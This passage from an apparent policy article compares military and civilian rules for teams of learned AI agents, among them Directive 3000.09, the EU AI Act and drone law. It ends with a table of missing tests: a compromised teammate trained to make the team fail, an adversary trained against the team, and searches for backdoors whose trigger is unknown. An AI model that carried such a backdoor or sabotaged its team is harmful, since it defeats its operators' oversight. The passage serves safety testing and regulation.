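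Existing law prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, so the opponents are right that learned teams are already subject to law. But the law does not specify how much testing a state must do before it can claim to know those effects. One state could field a team after testing it against a scripted opponent, while another might require tests against an opponent trained to defeat the team. A treaty could set a common minimum standard for testing. The ICRC's two proposals would keep a learned team away from the targets it is most likely to misjudge, but they would not make the team coordinate better or resist a captured member.

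### Rules for civilian teams

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It can apply once someone puts a military system to civilian use, for instance by adapting battlefield software for farming.

Civilian teams of AI agents that control traffic or power grids may be "high-risk" under the EU AI Act if they serve as safety components. The duties for such systems, which take effect in stages, include risk management, event logs, human oversight and protection against attacks such as poisoned training data and deliberately misleading inputs. The Act is also more specific about retraining than Directive 3000.09. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned the change and documented it in the original assessment. A developer could therefore define in advance how far a team may change through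 retraining, and test the team across that range.

Civilian drones fall mainly under aviation law. In the EU, operators need authorisation for flights that exceed the limits for low-risk use, usually based on a risk assessment. Under Part 107, the standard US rules for small drones, one pilot may not fly several at once without a waiver. Both systems can require an operator to show that a group flight is safe, but neither was written for learned coordination. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply to factory and warehouse robots from January 2027, covers safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour.

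### Tests that no rule names

None of these rules explicitly requires a test with a hostile teammate. Officials could demand one under Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to resist "interference by unauthorized parties", but a developer could argue that tests of the radio and passwords are enough. The table compares tests that learned teams need with the closest existing duties.

| Test | Closest existing duty | What the duty leaves open |
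|---|---|---|
| Train one member to make the finished team fail | Resist interference by unauthorised parties (Directive 3000.09) | Whether the adversary may control a member |
| Train an opponent against the finished team | Test against adaptive adversaries (Directive 3000.09) | How long the opponent may practise, and what it may know |
| Mix old and new versions, or different suppliers | Retest after changes (Directive 3000.09) | Whether a new version must work with old teammates |
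| Remove a member, or cut some of the radio links | Test in realistic conditions (Directive 3000.09) | How many losses the team must survive |
| Search for a backdoor | Guard against poisoned training data (AI Act, high-risk civilian systems) | What counts as an adequate search when nobody knows the trigger |

The Pentagon could add all five tests without waiting for Congress or a treaty. Its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation already oversees the standards for realistic testing of these weapons, and the Senate draft would give that office more duties. But according to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. Training a new attacker for each version of a team would also add to the office's work.
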